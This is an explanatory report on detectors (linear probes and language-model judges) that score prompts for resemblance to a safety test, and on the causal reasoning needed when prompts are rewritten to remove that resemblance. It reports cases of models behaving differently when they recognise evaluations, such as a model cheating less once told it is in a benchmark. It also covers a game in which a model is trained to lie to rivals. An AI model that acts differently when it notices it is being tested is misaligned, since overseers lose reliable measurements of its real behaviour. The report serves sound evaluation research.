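# When a detector's score shows what an edit does to a model: rewritten inputs, spurious features and causal claims

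## Detectors, rewritten inputs and the inference that joins them

A language model's behaviour depends on both what an input asks for and what it looks like. Researchers often want to know how much one property of the input matters, such as whether it resembles a safety test. They can't adjust such a property directly, so they rewrite inputs until a classifier that scores them for the property gives a different score, then compare the model's behaviour on the original and rewritten versions. If the behaviour changes too, they attribute the change to the property.

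The classifier in such a study is called a detector, and the property its builders want it to measure is the target property. A detector is named for its target property, but its score may track something else, so what it measures has to be tested. The two main kinds of detector are probes, which take the numbers inside a model as input, and judges, which are language models that take text as input.

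### Probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a high-dimensional space. A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It relies on the assumption that models encode many high-level concepts as directions in that space. This assumption has often held, though *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites features that no single direction captures.

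The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. As *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes the recipe, one collects activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, collects them again on prompts that read as ordinary use, and takes the difference of the two means. With μ for a mean:

v = (μ_test − μ_real) / ‖μ_test − μ_real‖

The division gives the direction v a length of 1. The probe scores a new input by taking the dot product of v with each token's activations and averaging over the tokens. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and test prompts averaged (3, 1) while real ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing by its length gives (1, 0), so the score is the average of the first number and ignores the second. An input whose activations average (2.5, 7) scores 2.5. The probe measures whatever made the first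 number larger in the test prompts, and nothing in the arithmetic ties that to the word "test".

Nguyen and colleagues built probes this way for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They trained one probe per layer on each of six training sets, 480 in all, and kept the best layer for each set. The training set that carried over best to other data was a very simple one that contrasted the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation. Its best layer was the 23rd. That is fairly typical, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the strongest probes across 35 models were a little before the middle layer.

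Other researchers construct their prompts more carefully. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same underlying task once as a user's request for help and once as part of a benchmark or test. The two prompts in a pair match in style, length and topic, so that anything they share cancels in the subtraction.

Logistic regression is the other common method. It looks for weights w and a constant b such that

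p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

comes as close as possible to the labels, where a stands for the activations and p for the probability that the input is a test. A difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups. Logistic regression fits the boundary between them, and puts weight on any number that helps. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes of this sort on the activations of each prompt's last token, and warns that a probe's accuracy does not reveal what it has picked up, because a classifier may exploit anything that correlates with the labels. If every test in the training data is multiple-choice and every real prompt is chatty, layout alone predicts the label. Layout is then a spurious feature: it goes with the label without being the target property.

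The same procedure can produce detectors for things other than tests. It gives a detector of harmful requests if the two sets contain harmful and harmless requests, or of lying if they contain deceptive and honest answers. Researchers have already used the difference of means to find directions for refusal and for truthfulness.

### Judges

A judge gets a text and a question about it. It needs no access to activations, so it also works with models available only through a paid interface. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, show the judge a transcript and then ask, for example, whether a user will use the output or an evaluator will score it. They wrote and collected 20 such questions. For each judge, they tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best one, because questions that suit one model can do little better than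 chance on another. A transcript's score is the share of questions to which the judge answers "evaluation", so five questions allow only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

Using the word "evaluation" in the question may make a judge more likely to classify an exchange as one. Some of the questions therefore avoid the word and ask, for example, whether the exchange seems to have developed naturally.

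### From score to flag

Turning a detector's score into a yes-or-no flag requires a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues chose the one that maximised Youden's J, which is the share of tests flagged plus the share of real inputs left unflagged, minus one. They set the threshold on one dataset and used it on all the others. This is demanding because the detector's scores have to keep both the same order and the same level on new data.

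The usual measure of a detector, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Suppose three tests (the positives) score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real prompts (the negatives) score 0.5 and 0.2. The test scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.55 flags two of the tests and neither real prompt. If every score is halved, the AUROC is still 0.83, but the same threshold flags nothing.

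Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks examples backwards, which can easily be fixed by reversing the sign of its scores. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) therefore reports how far each probe's AUROC lies from 0.5 in either direction. This distance grew with model size across 15 models.

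The probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose scored 0.816. On the same data, a random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598, so even crude surface features carried a little information about the label. The twelve judges that Li and colleagues compared scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts. Each of these figures depends on the dataset as well as the detector, so the same detector may score differently on other data.

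### Evaluation awareness

Most of the recent cases concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and any change in behaviour that follows. Developers base release decisions partly on test results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as ways the company finds out how its models behave. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the company's warning that if a model recognises a test, the result may overstate or understate how often the model will misbehave in real use.

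Models can behave worse when they notice a test, although the usual worry is that they behave better. Infobae describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models on a test of respect for warnings with roughly matching sessions of real coding work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model identified the purpose correctly, and 22.8% of the time when it mistook the test for one of resistance to malicious instructions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise objects to treating evaluation awareness as a single quantity.

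Willison (2025) quotes the system card (the report that accompanies a release) for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from three extreme scenarios because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Such awareness may not change behaviour much, though. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real usage, but saw only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape some concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that this leaves open how much the behaviour changed and in which direction. Rewriting studies try to measure both.

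It is also unclear what a detector of evaluation awareness should detect. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, distinguish between measuring it by asking the model, by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and by reading its activations. These methods can give very different results. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the rate of bringing up the subject unasked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

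A label based on a prompt's source may not match how the prompt looks or how the model treats it. A benchmark question is labeled "test" even if the model treats it as an ordinary request, and a real user who tries to trick the model may look very much like an evaluator. Coming from a test, looking like a test and being treated as a test by the model are separate properties, and a detector's name is ambiguous until the study specifies which one it refers to.

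### The inference

Suppose a safety test asks a model to summarise a factory's inspection report. The prompt has the headings SCENARIO and TASK, and the report includes a failed pressure test that the manager would rather leave out. A study of the kind at issue would go like this:

1. The researcher scores the prompt for resemblance to a test. It gets 0.8, above a threshold of 0.5.
2. A second language model rewrites the prompt as a hurried message from the manager, with instructions to keep the task the same.
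3. The researcher scores the rewrite. It gets 0.3, so the flag is gone.
4. The researcher runs the model under study many times on both versions. It leaves out the failed pressure test in 10% of summaries of the original and 30% of summaries of the rewrite.

The researcher concludes that the model behaves better because the prompt looks like a test, so the original test result overstates how well it behaves in real use. Nguyen and colleagues had suggested using probe scores to guide automatic rewrites like this, and Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) did so with the same probe in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*. One of their rewrites raised a prompt's score from 0.0190 to 0.1071, just above a threshold of 0.103, on a scale where higher scores mean the prompt is closer to real use.

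Some edits are so simple that a detector is hardly needed to show what they changed in the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a prompt, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. In this quick experiment, which the author calls tentative, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A rewriter that recasts a whole prompt changes many things at once, so the detector's score becomes the main evidence that the intended change is among them.

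### Why a rewrite is a distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a detector was trained on and those it is applied to. Rewriting deliberately creates one. Training data often contrast benchmark questions with logged conversations, and a rewritten test belongs to neither group because its task comes from a benchmark, its layout imitates a chat, and a language model wrote its sentences. In the training data, task and layout indicated the same label, so a detector could fit the labels equally well by relying on either. In the rewritten test they indicate different labels, so the score depends on how much weight the detector gives each, which the training labels did not determine.

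Even the choice of rewriter may matter. Li and colleagues took real, non-test conversations with six different models and had each model score how much every conversation looked like a test. Which model had written the responses explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when it should have explained none. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The effect came mainly from the style of the generated text and persisted when the researchers regenerated up to nine of the last messages with another model. The study varied responses, not rewritten prompts, so the figure does not apply directly to rewriters. But it gives reason to expect that rewriting a prompt with a language model will change the score somewhat, whatever the rewriter is told to do.

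### What has to be true

The conclusion about the factory prompt rests on three assumptions. The first is that the edit changes the target property and leaves the substance alone (who asks, what they want and what would count as a good answer). This assumption fails if the rewriter, in shortening the message, drops a line saying that the workers will rely on the summary. Leaving out the failed pressure test then looks less harmful, and the model might go along with it more often for that reason. The edit may also fail to change the target property. For example, removing the headings could lower the score while the dilemma remains so neat that the model still takes the prompt for a test.

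The held-out data, the labelled inputs kept back to test the detector, must also be able to show when the detector is responding to the wrong feature. A detector that responds only to headings would have a perfect AUROC of 1 on 100 tests with headings and 100 real prompts without them. Adding 100 tests without headings and 100 real prompts with them would lower its AUROC to 0.5. No amount of extra data in which only the tests have headings would reveal the fault.

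Finally, the edit must not also change a spurious feature. The rewriter removed the headings. A detector that responds to headings will give a lower score as a result, and if the model writes more careful summaries for formally laid-out prompts, its behaviour will change too. The score and the behaviour then both change as the researchers hoped, though resemblance to a test played no part. A better detector solves only part of this problem. Even if it responds only to the target property, the rewrite may also be shorter, and if the length is what changed the summaries, the score is correct but the conclusion about the model is still false.

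## Stating the causal claim

The claim that "the model behaves better because the prompt looks like a test" compares a prompt with one the researcher does not have, in which the same person makes the same request without the resemblance to a test. Statisticians express such claims in terms of potential outcomes, which are the results that one unit would give under each of two conditions. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) use the example of a forum post that could carry either a female or a male icon beside its author's name. The post's two potential outcomes are the number of likes it would get with the female icon and the number it would get with the male icon. The icon's effect on that post is the difference between them.

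For a prompt, let x₁ be the version that has the target property and x₀ a version that lacks it but is otherwise the same. Let Y(x) be the rate at which the model refuses x over many runs, since the same prompt can get different responses. The effect of the property on the refusal rate for that prompt is Y(x₁) − Y(x₀). The same definition applies to any other behaviour that a researcher can count.

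In medicine, only one of the two outcomes ever happens, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. With a language model, a researcher can observe both outcomes by running the model afresh on each version of the prompt. A prompt that already looks like a test can serve as x₁, but somebody has to write x₀, and their rewrite, x′, may not match it.

### Three effects

A rewriting study involves three quantities that are easy to run together. With s(x) for the detector's score, and each difference taken as "with the property" minus "without":

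score effect = average of s(x) − s(x′)

edit effect = average of Y(x) − Y(x′)

property effect = average of Y(x₁) − Y(x₀)

The study measures the score effect and the edit effect. Its conclusion is about the property effect. For prompts that had the property to begin with, x is x₁, and adding and subtracting Y(x₀) gives

edit effect = property effect + average of [Y(x₀) − Y(x′)]

The last term is the difference in behaviour between the ideal rewrite and the actual one. Both off-target changes and any part of the property that the rewriter failed to remove contribute to it. The detector's score is not in the equation. A fall in the score can be evidence that x′ has lost the property, but not that everything else stayed the same.

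In the factory example, omissions of the failed pressure test rose from 10% to 30%, an edit effect of −20 points. Suppose a more careful writer makes the prompt look real but keeps the line saying workers will rely on the summary, and the model then omits the failure 12% of the time. The property effect would be −2 points, and the other −18 would come from the missing line. The score effect of 0.5 is equally consistent with any other division of the −20 points.

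In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found the same error term in their study of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Their rewriter, GPT-4o, nearly always corrected typos, whatever they told it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore also measured the effect of correcting typos, and they adjusted for this by rewriting the rewrite.

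### Which inputs the average covers

An average effect also depends on the inputs in the average. Let T = 1 for inputs that have the property as they stand and T = 0 for those that lack it, and write E for an average. Reber and colleagues distinguish

ATE = E[Y(x₁) − Y(x₀)]

ATT = E[Y(x₁) − Y(x₀) | T = 1]

ATU = E[Y(x₁) − Y(x₀) | T = 0]

These are the average treatment effects over all inputs (ATE), over the "treated" inputs, which have the property (ATT), and over the "untreated" inputs, which lack it (ATU). If a share p of inputs has the property, ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the three to be equal, and found that they can differ substantially.

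A study that rewrites only test-like prompts estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT). It compares those prompts with versions that look real, and never makes an ordinary request look like a test. The ATT is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a benchmark makes the model look better than it is. A developer who wants to know what would happen if a customer's request happened to be laid out like an exam question needs the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU).

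The two are likely to differ because a property can change refusals only where the model might refuse. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models in English and five Indian languages, with and without a cue announcing a safety evaluation. The cue raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 points on average and of benign prompts by 3.9. If one in ten prompts to a service looked like a test, and the effect were 13.8 points on those and 3.9 on the rest, the ATE would be 0.1 × 13.8 + 0.9 × 3.9, or about 4.9 points. That is roughly a third of what a study of the test-like prompts alone would report.

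A study that rewrites every prompt flagged by a detector estimates the average effect for the flagged subgroup, which includes real requests flagged by mistake and excludes tests the detector missed. This average equals the ATT only if the flags are right or the errors happen not to change it.

### A detector that predicts refusals and an edit that changes none

Suppose a researcher has 200 test prompts and 200 requests from real use. Most of the tests have headings and numbered parts, and most of the real requests are free-form. The model refuses 30% of the tests and 10% of the real requests, regardless of layout. The detector is supposed to identify tests, but it responds to structured formatting.

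| | Structured (flagged) | Free-form (not flagged) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 180 prompts, 54 refusals | 20 prompts, 6 refusals | 200 prompts, 60 refusals |
| Real use | 20 prompts, 2 refusals | 180 prompts, 18 refusals | 200 prompts, 20 refusals |
| All | 200 prompts, 56 refusals (28%) | 200 prompts, 24 refusals (12%) | 400 prompts, 80 refusals (20%) |

This detector is good by the usual standards. It classifies 90% of the prompts correctly, and the model refuses flagged prompts more than twice as often as unflagged ones. The researcher then strips only the headings and numbering from all 200 flagged prompts, and the detector no longer flags any of them. The model still refuses 56 of them. Layout never affected its refusals, so the edit effect is zero even though the score effect is as large as it can be.

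These results do not show that looking like a test makes no difference to this model. If all the tests have the target property and none of the real requests do, two explanations fit every number in the table. In the first, the model refuses only harmful requests, and 60 of the tests are harmful but only 20 of the real requests are, so the property effect is zero. In the second, harmful requests are equally common in both groups, but the model recognises tests by their neat, invented dilemmas and refuses more of them as a result, so the property effect on tests is 20 points. Both explanations predict that removing the headings will have no effect.

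An edit can also change the model's behaviour without clearing the detector's flag. Suppose the rewriter keeps the headings in the structured tests but replaces each invented scenario with the untidy details of a job in progress. If the model had been recognising tests by their scenarios, its refusals on those 180 prompts fall from 54 to 18, lowering its refusal rate on all 200 flagged prompts from 28% to 10%. The detector still flags all 200 because it responds to headings. A researcher who kept only the rewrites that cleared the flag would therefore discard this edit, even though it reduced refusals.

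Even this result has another possible explanation. If the model refuses only harmful requests, the rewriter could have caused the same fall by making 36 of them harmless while filling in the details. The edit would then have an effect even though the property had none.

### Refusals on prompts labelled as tests

Actual data also show a gap like the table's 20-point difference between tests and real requests. In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) used 200 prompts from a collection published by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Half were labelled as evaluations and half as deployment. Jonnalagadda pre-registered the study, filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before running it. Six models answered each prompt twice, once after a neutral instruction and once after a note saying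 that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment.

All six models refused evaluation prompts more often than deployment prompts. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points for Kimi K2 to 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, and it remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons for every model except Kimi K2. Under the neutral instruction, Opus refused 18% of evaluation prompts and 2% of deployment prompts.

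A difference between groups like this one combines two things:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = ATT + (E[Y(x₀) | T = 1] − E[Y(x₀) | T = 0])

The part in brackets is a baseline difference, which is how far apart the groups' refusal rates would be if none of the prompts had the property. In the 400-prompt example, the 20-point gap is all baseline difference if harmful content explains the refusals, and all effect if resemblance to a test explains them. The labels alone are not enough to separate the effect from the baseline difference. A gap of zero would not prove that the property has no effect either, since an effect of 10 points and a baseline difference of −10 would cancel.

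Jonnalagadda therefore calls the result predictive, not causal. Nobody assigned the labels at random, so topic, format and the amount of safety-related content may all differ between the two groups. About half of the evaluation prompts were tests of alignment, which give a model more to refuse than most everyday requests do. The gap is still good evidence that a refusal rate measured on these evaluation prompts will not carry over to the deployment prompts. Predicting refusals doesn't require a causal claim, but anyone who plans to edit the prompts needs one.

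Jonnalagadda did control the added note. Each prompt appeared with and without it, so the baseline difference is zero by design. Averaged over all 200 prompts, the note changed no model's refusal rate by more than 1.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero.

Comparing this with the gap of 7.5 to 13 points is not enough to show that the models were responding to content rather than to any resemblance to a test. The note is only one way of signalling a test, and its mention of deployment behaviour might encourage a model to comply. Evaluation prompts may also look so much like tests already that announcing a test adds little.

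The average also combines effects that run in opposite directions. In a follow-up on 297 alignment tests, the same note lowered Opus's refusal rate by 6.7 points and raised that of Alibaba's Qwen3 by 5.4. Among the original 200 prompts, Qwen3's refusal rate rose by 5.7 points on alignment tests, although that increase could be due to chance, and fell by 6.4 points on capability tests. A claim about "the effect of the evaluation cue" therefore has to specify the cue, the model and the prompts.

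### Consistency: one property, many edits

Feder and colleagues list the assumptions that let a researcher infer a causal effect from data. Randomisation, or running the model on both versions of every prompt, addresses the concern that different kinds of prompt received different treatments, but it does not ensure consistency, the assumption that each level of the treatment has a single potential outcome. In the forum example, consistency fails if some female icons are red and some blue, the colours attract different numbers of likes, and nobody recorded the colour. Assigning icons at random would still give an average over an unknown mixture of colours.

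There are many ways to rewrite a prompt so that it doesn't look like a test. A rewriter can remove headings, add spelling mistakes, mention a real company or put the request in the middle of a long conversation. Suppose the model refuses 30% of the original prompts, 25% when they are rewritten as hurried chat messages and 15% when they are rewritten as forwarded emails. The edit effect is 5 percentage points for chat and 15 for email. A study that mixed the two equally would report 10, which is wrong for both edits and would change with the mixture. Recording how each rewrite removes the property, and reporting the kinds separately, avoids this problem.

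A more specific instruction narrows the range of versions, but it also defines the property being changed. Reber and colleagues note that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" ask for different changes. Feder and colleagues use the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject matter counts as part of the dialect. The same question arises when researchers rewrite prompts that look like tests. The rewriter should change a neat moral dilemma if it is part of what makes the prompt look like a test, but changing it is off-target if it is part of the prompt's substance. No statistic can settle which it is, so the researcher has to decide before writing the edits.

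### Overlap: inputs that could have gone either way

Feder and colleagues' other requirement, positivity, is also known as overlap. Among inputs that share the same values x of the other relevant features X, some must have the property and some must lack it:

0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1

The 400 prompts meet this condition for layout, since both layouts include tests and real requests. The researcher can therefore compare tests with real requests within each layout. The result is 30% for tests and 10% for real requests in both, so the researcher can rule out layout as the source of the gap. If all the tests had been structured and all the real requests free-form, this comparison would have been impossible. An experiment that crosses layout with purpose would create the missing combinations.

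Other features, such as harmfulness, would need the same treatment as layout. We can't hold the whole text fixed, because the property is itself a feature of the text and could then not vary. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes learning a condensed representation of each text. The representation keeps the information needed to account for confounding, meaning features that affect both the property and the outcome, and discards enough of the rest to restore overlap. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a trade-off between overlap and fidelity, which is how well the representation captures the rest of the text. If the representation leaves out harmfulness, the effect of harmfulness can be mistaken for an effect of the property. A representation that records every phrase may identify the tests perfectly and leave no real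 requests to compare them with.

Rewriting avoids this statistical problem by producing the missing text, but some texts can't sensibly exist. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else constant. A bare multiple-choice question with options A to D is a similar case. A real user might paste one in, but removing the request for a letter would change the task. For such a prompt, neither x₀ nor the property's effect is well defined. A study does better to exclude these prompts and limit its claim to inputs that could plausibly have taken either form.

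### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long had to decide when a change in one measurement can stand in for a change in another. A trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers measure something that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, and use it as a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a correlation with the true endpoint is not enough to earn the name. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true endpoint, and leaving out the timing of events, which Prentice's own formulas include, the working criteria are

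P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The equality requires that the treatment add nothing to a prediction of the outcome once the surrogate is known. The inequality requires only that the surrogate carry some information about the outcome.

Prentice wrote the criteria for clinical trials, and this report applies them to detectors only by analogy. Here Z is whether a prompt has been through the rewriter, S is the detector's flag and Y is refusal. The 400 prompts can be treated as a trial with two arms. One arm leaves all 400 unchanged, and the other removes the structure from the flagged ones. In the unedited arm, the model refuses 28% of flagged prompts and 12% of unflagged ones, so the inequality holds. In the edited arm, every prompt is unflagged and the model refuses 20% of them. The equality fails because the refusal rate for unflagged prompts differs between the arms. A study without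 edits can check only the inequality.

Surrogates in medicine and in rewriting fail in closely similar ways. Prentice repeats a warning from Wittes, Lakatos and Probstfield that a treatment may lower a risk factor in a way that has no bearing on the disease. Removing the headings did the same to the flag. A treatment may also affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. For example, a cancer drug can shrink tumours and still kill patients through its toxicity. The missing line about the factory workers likewise changes the summaries, but not through any resemblance to a test.

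In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats that are associated with cardiac death. The drug was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, cite VanderWeele's 2013 work for the point that even a high correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule out the paradox.

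A rewriter could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose it turns the 200 flagged prompts into short, hurried messages and, to save space, cuts the sentences explaining why the user needs the information. The detector no longer flags any of the prompts, and from the table we would expect refusals to fall from 28% towards 12%. But without the explanations the requests seem less trustworthy, and the model refuses 35% of them.

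Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, evidence that a detector's score tracks behaviour when a rewriter changes a prompt's tone does not show that it will do so when an edit changes the layout.

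The criteria are demanding, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* judges them conceptually important but of limited practical use. It also describes an alternative, principal stratification, which compares the potential outcomes of the same individuals under each treatment. This approach requires, among other things, that a treatment affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. The edit that kept the headings and changed the scenarios violates this requirement, because refusals fell while every flag stayed in place.

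Doctors use surrogate endpoints because the true endpoint is slow or costly to observe, but a researcher can observe a model's refusal in seconds. Relying on a surrogate is most dangerous when someone rewrites a benchmark until the detector stops flagging it, then treats it as realistic without comparing the model's behaviour before and after the rewrite.

Landesberg and Narayan show how little extra measurement may be needed. They use a judge's score S as a surrogate for expensive ratings of a model's responses, and learn a function f that predicts the rating Y from the score. For each new system, they then collect a small sample of true ratings to check that the average of Y − f(S) is close to zero. The predictions held up for three variants of the original system but were on average 0.31 too high for a deliberately unhelpful one. The equivalent for rewrites is to check the predictions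 for each kind of edit against a sample of the model's actual behaviour. In the 400-prompt example, the flag predicts that the model will refuse 12% of the reformatted prompts, but the model refuses 28%. A random sample of 100 would normally be enough to expose the difference.

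## Testing what the detector responds to

Researchers can check a detector for spurious features before they apply it to rewrites. They need inputs that have either the target property or the suspected feature, but not both, such as tests written as casual messages and real requests laid out like exam questions. Most training data contain few such inputs, so detectors often learn the wrong feature.

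### Why the stronger feature wins

Consider a difference-of-means probe trained on tests that all have headings and real requests that have none. Suppose that being a test shifts a prompt's activations by a vector a, and that having headings shifts them by b. The average test then differs from the average real request by a + b, so the probe's direction is

v = a + b

(The usual division by length rescales every score equally and makes no difference here.) Let a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 3), and measure scores from a free-form real request, which gets 0. A test with headings scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, so a threshold of 5 separates the training data perfectly. But a real request with headings scores 9, and the probe flags it. A free-form test scores 1, and the probe misses it. In general,

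v·b − v·a = ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²

so the probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further.

Logistic regression has a similar bias. Researchers usually add a penalty on the squared weights to stop the probe from fitting noise. If headings change one activation by 10 and being a test changes another by 1, a weight of 0.1 on the first separates the classes as well as a weight of 1 on the second. The penalty is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show that, in general, the penalty for relying on a direction is inversely proportional to the variance of the data along it. They propose whitening the activations before training, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.

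Whitening needs no labels for the spurious feature, so it can help even when nobody knows what that feature is. In a simulation where the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on data where the two were unrelated, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. But the improvement depends on the 10% of examples that break the pattern. If two features coincide in every training example, whitening can't determine which one the researcher meant.

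Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, measured which of two features a classifier follows when both coincide in its training data. The researchers took 37 two-valued features of a text, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and accurate or false. For each of 663 pairs of features, they trained classifiers on texts in which the two coincided and tested them on texts in which the pairing was reversed. For example, they trained classifiers to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. They could assign each feature a single number for its strength, much like a chess rating. For probes, the difference between two strengths predicted which feature the probe would follow in 96.5% of the pairs they left out when calculating the ratings.

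A feature's strength for a probe closely followed how far it moved the average activations, as the formula above predicts. Language and odd spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest. Lying was nearly as weak even when every sentence in a text was a blatant lie. A probe for lying will therefore tend to learn almost any feature of style that coincides with lying in its training data.

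Giving headings to half the tests and half the real requests removes the coincidence, because b then contributes equally to both averages and cancels in the subtraction, leaving v = a. In the numerical example, every test then scores 1 and every real request scores 0, with or without headings. (If a and b are not at right angles, headings still shift the score by a·b, but logistic regression can learn to correct for that from the same data.) Supplying only one of the two missing combinations is less reliable. In the Qwen experiments, supplying one was enough to get the other right for 69% of pairs, and most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

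### Two labels that agree on every example

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for the extreme case, in which two possible labels agree on every training example, so it's impossible to tell from the data which one a probe measures. The experiments use a game in which the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit is always the answer the game calls for.

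Jayabahu trained the open model Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing well, until it answered every rival falsely. A probe fitted on conversations with allies to predict the true bit then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. In rival conversations, the answer the game calls for is always the opposite of the true bit, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 as a detector of that answer. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally and rival conversations together, it predicted the true bit perfectly on the same held-out conversations, so the model's activations still contained that information. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

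This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may just be reading a copy of it.

Testing on held-out conversations with allies would not have exposed the problem. In a version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified held-out ally conversations without error. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

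### Crossing layout with purpose

Devbunova applied the remedy to evaluation-awareness probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The usual training data lack tests in conversational form and real requests in benchmark form, so Devbunova added both.

The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard collections of exam-style questions and word problems. The real requests were the opening messages of chats in ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. For conversational tests, Devbunova used the first turn of dialogues in MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. For the remaining combination, the language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted the ShareGPT requests by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewrote the suitable ones as benchmark items, such as questions with exactly four options. It was instructed to keep the task and not to mention an evaluation.

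Length could have been another shortcut, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT request had 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ShareGPT requests from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. This matched the lengths of only the two original groups. The rewritten requests were still slightly longer, and the MuTual turns were shorter.

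The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows the share of each group that each probe flagged as tests, using activations from layer 24.

| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark form | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
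| Real requests in conversational form | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark form | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe is nearly perfect on the two groups it was trained on and almost always wrong on the other two. With each group weighted equally, its accuracy is 51%, barely above chance, compared with 98% for the paired probe. Results at the other layers were similar.

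Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout. The standard probe flagged almost none of these, so it was responding to the benchmark template and not to formality.

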